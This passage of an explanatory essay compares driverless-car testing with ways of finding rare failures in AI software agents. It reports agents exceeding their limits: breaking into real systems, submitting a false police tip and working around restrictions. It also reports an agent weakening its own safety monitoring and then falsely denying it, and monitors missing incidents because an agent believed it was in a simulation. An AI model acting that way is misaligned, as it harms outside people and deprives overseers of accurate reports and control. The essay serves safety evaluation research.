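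A test programme could also fill all 3,000 cells without testing properties the grid's designers left out, such as whether a stop sign is hand-held. Adding a category for dark traffic signals wouldn't have exposed the fault behind the San Francisco jams, since Waymo's cars had handled such signals in earlier outages. The grid would also have needed a category for the number of cars requesting help at the same time.

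Coverage is more useful for finding gaps. In a grid of this kind, the Las Vegas data would leave every cell for rain and darkness empty. The company could then test in those conditions or keep its cars out of them.

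## Do these methods work for trials of AI software agents?

An AI software agent is a language model that carries out a task on a computer. It writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers call the full record a transcript, which corresponds to the log of one car's drive. Their fleet data are the transcripts from test environments, from their own staff's use of the agent and from previews for a limited number of customers.

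In some ways, an agent's transcripts are easier to work with than a car's recordings. A transcript contains the text the agent read, so engineers don't have to work out whether dirt on a camera hid a sign. Other language models can read it and flag suspicious passages. Engineers can also restart the agent from any step and see what it does next, whereas Volvo's engineers often couldn't rerun a haul-truck incident when they began to investigate it.

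These methods are harder to apply to agents in other ways. Driverless cars all do much the same job, but people ask agents to fix software, analyse statistics or fill in forms, and no grid of conditions covers every request. Whether an action counts as a failure often depends on what the user meant to allow. Models also change quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents, each involving a different model, in which its agents broke into real outside systems.

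### What should a failure rate count?

Software agents have no agreed unit of exposure, like the mile for vehicles. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives some rates per completion, or single model response. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

A long task can take hundreds of completions, so a fault that is rare per completion can be much more common per task. Suppose a task takes 500 completions, and one completion in 10,000 gets around a restriction. If the completions that do so occur at random, about one task in 20 will contain at least one. If they come in groups of 50 within the same task, only one task in 1,000 will.

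Rates per run are hard to compare too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found six runs in which an agent had broken into a real system.

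The first rate is roughly 5,000 times the second. But AISI had deliberately connected its exercise to the internet, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection. Anthropic was also counting a narrower kind of event, across several models. Dividing the number of events by the number of runs with a working connection would be fairer, just as counting school-bus violations per encounter with a stopped bus is more informative than counting them per mile.

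### Searching 481 million transcripts

The four break-ins began when a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine and was told that it had no internet access. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. Four of the seven runs in the assessment belonged to one incident and attacked the same target, so the seven runs are not seven independent failures.

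Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. It had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. They included a fourth incident, from January. The model involved, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was out of date by August, and Anthropic has investigated that incident in less depth.

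The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review in the second. A human reviewer would have needed more than 150 years at two minutes per transcript, which is an optimistic estimate because each of the break-in runs contained 10 to 34 hours of work. The search found the four known incidents again, and no others of similar or greater severity.

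Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, but a filter that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about them before it began the wider search. The first stage would have discarded misbehaviour that showed no sign of internet access, such as an agent deleting files on a closed network.

A reviewing model can also make the same mistake as the agent it reviews. Anthropic tested monitors that read agents' reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Waymo's Critic could have a similar weakness because it shares a base model with the driving software.

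Hiding the agent's reasoning from the reviewer might help. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the preceding text. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to treat the results as signs of a real system. Similarly, in Volvo's study, the agent that found the fault at the ramp had never seen the reporter's theory. But Anthropic's monitors caught the other incidents from the reasoning, so a developer would probably want some reviewers that see the reasoning and some that don't. Reviewers also need checking, since Anthropic's case studies of misbehaving agents include an agent that mislabelled a transcript.

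### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour. Agents exploited a flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article, that the company found these cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July.

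Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip from a supposed witness. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and that the police heard of it on 7 October. Anthropic gives the second date as 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip never reached the detectives because it had gone to spam.

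A search for break-ins could easily miss this, because filling in a form is an ordinary action. Anthropic found the tip 19 days after it published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. The police also had little chance of tracing the tip, because Claude had left the name and contact fields empty, whereas somebody who sees a robotaxi misbehave can usually tell whose car it is.

The fault was partly in the instructions. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Adding forms to the list would prevent this failure but not failures caused by other omissions. Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps a model from completing its task, the model works around it instead of stopping. If that's right,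 many failures that look different share one fault, and a single repair could prevent many of them.

Bot Mutiny also lists what Anthropic changed:

- It cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
- It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.
- It began moving internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment.
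- It built tools that blocked every one of the published cases when it tested them.

The last result is weaker than it sounds because the company already knew about those cases. A fairer test would use cases the tools' developers had not seen.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors agents as they run. If an agent aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut the delay from months to seconds for behaviour that the classifier recognises.

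### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI has also published cases of its agents misbehaving. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) puts the total at 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A company may publish a failure long after finding it, and the delay matters to the people affected. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

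When several agents share a task, a search that reads transcripts one at a time could miss a failure, because each transcript may contain only a harmless-looking part of it. Engineers would have to link related transcripts before searching them. Сизов reports that some of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites. In each of the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents, the agent worked alone, so one transcript contained the whole event.

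An agent that works on its developer's computers may be able to interfere with the systems that monitor it, which a car can hardly do. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for a report on risks in early 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs.

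In October, however, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Developers therefore have good reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them. A catalogue of known incidents can't show how often agents have successfully hidden something, because nobody would have reported those cases.

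### Restarting an agent partway through

Once a search has found an incident, engineers can restart the agent many times from the same step and compare what happens. Anthropic calls this resampling. One of its four incidents ended when an internal research model identified the systems it was attacking as real and stopped. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the good ending may have been luck, even though the original transcript alone is fairly reassuring.

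Engineers can also edit what the agent reads and see whether its actions change. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic gave it stronger hints that these systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but probably not the Mythos 5 one.

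These experiments changed Anthropic's diagnosis. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly wrote that it was in a simulation. In September, it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It found no single cause of the biased reasoning in the training data, so engineers have no equivalent of a faulty line of code to correct.

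### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Repeated runs also provide something like a near-miss measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure what they call a query's elicitation probability, which is how likely a model is to produce an unwanted behaviour in response to that query. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single run will probably record a refusal, but the elicitation probability is 0.1%.

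Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory to predict how risky the worst queries will be in a much larger set. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, their method assumes that

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In the hypothetical example below, a developer has tested 1,000 queries. The logarithm shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in $n$, and the forecast continues that pattern.

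| Share of queries | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Trying each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no failure. But if a model receives 100,000 queries, each with a one in 50,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

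In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested Claude models from 2024 with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of sampling many answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

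Forecasts based on the riskiest queries were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. They underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 50-fold error is too large for deciding that a model is safe enough to release, but such a forecast can still show a developer that a clean test is weak evidence of safety.

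In another experiment, Jones and colleagues tested behaviour closer to what worries developers of agents. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and combined them with multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying important data elsewhere. Their forecasts of how many system prompts would lead to the misaligned answer were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

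All the forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same mix as those in the test. A new kind of request can break this assumption. Similarly, near misses from late braking are a misleading guide if a car never detects a stopped lorry. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trials, but note that people may adapt their requests to the model or use it in new settings. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while widely used models handle billions of queries a day.

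Repeated sampling is less practical for long tasks, because sampling a ten-hour run 100 times takes 1,000 hours of the agent's work. Developers would probably have to restart from a few critical steps instead, and to do that they would need to know which steps were critical.

### When a model treats a trial as a test

A car's driving software normally has no information about whether it is being tested, but the text a language model reads may contain clues that it is in a test, and the model may behave differently as a result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This shows that the supposed audience can affect a model's output, although the finding concerns answers to questions asked afterwards, not how the model carried out a task.

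If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, its clean record will make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. By the formula for failure-free driving, 3,000 clean tests appear to support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on its failure rate. Only 300 of them provided evidence about real use, so the correct limit is one in 100. The developer can't make this correction without knowing how many tests the model recognised.

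The bias can also go the other way. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and in each of those runs they first described their surroundings as simulated. This was correct, and they might not have taken the same actions on a real network, so the 30% figure could overstate how often they would do so there. But Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated when it was on the real internet, and it still attacked.

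Transcripts from internal use and limited previews avoid part of this problem because the tasks are real. A model could still mistake real work for a test, as Mythos 5 apparently did, but the transcript would show what it does in that situation. Developers can also restart a model from a real transcript, so everything it has read up to that point is genuine. From then on, they have to simulate the websites and people it deals with, and mistakes in the simulation could reveal that it is a test.

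Connecting the agent to real websites would remove those mistakes but could lead to more false tips to the police. Anthropic cut off live internet access, which protects outsiders but may also make its tests easier for a model to recognise. A compromise would let agents read real pages but block any action that could change them, although this would give no evidence of what happens after an agent submits a form.

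Realistic data also cover only situations that have occurred. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution on the permitted systems. It encountered that combination only because someone had misconfigured a test. The company has since added such an exercise to its pre-release checks, and thinks other gaps probably remain.
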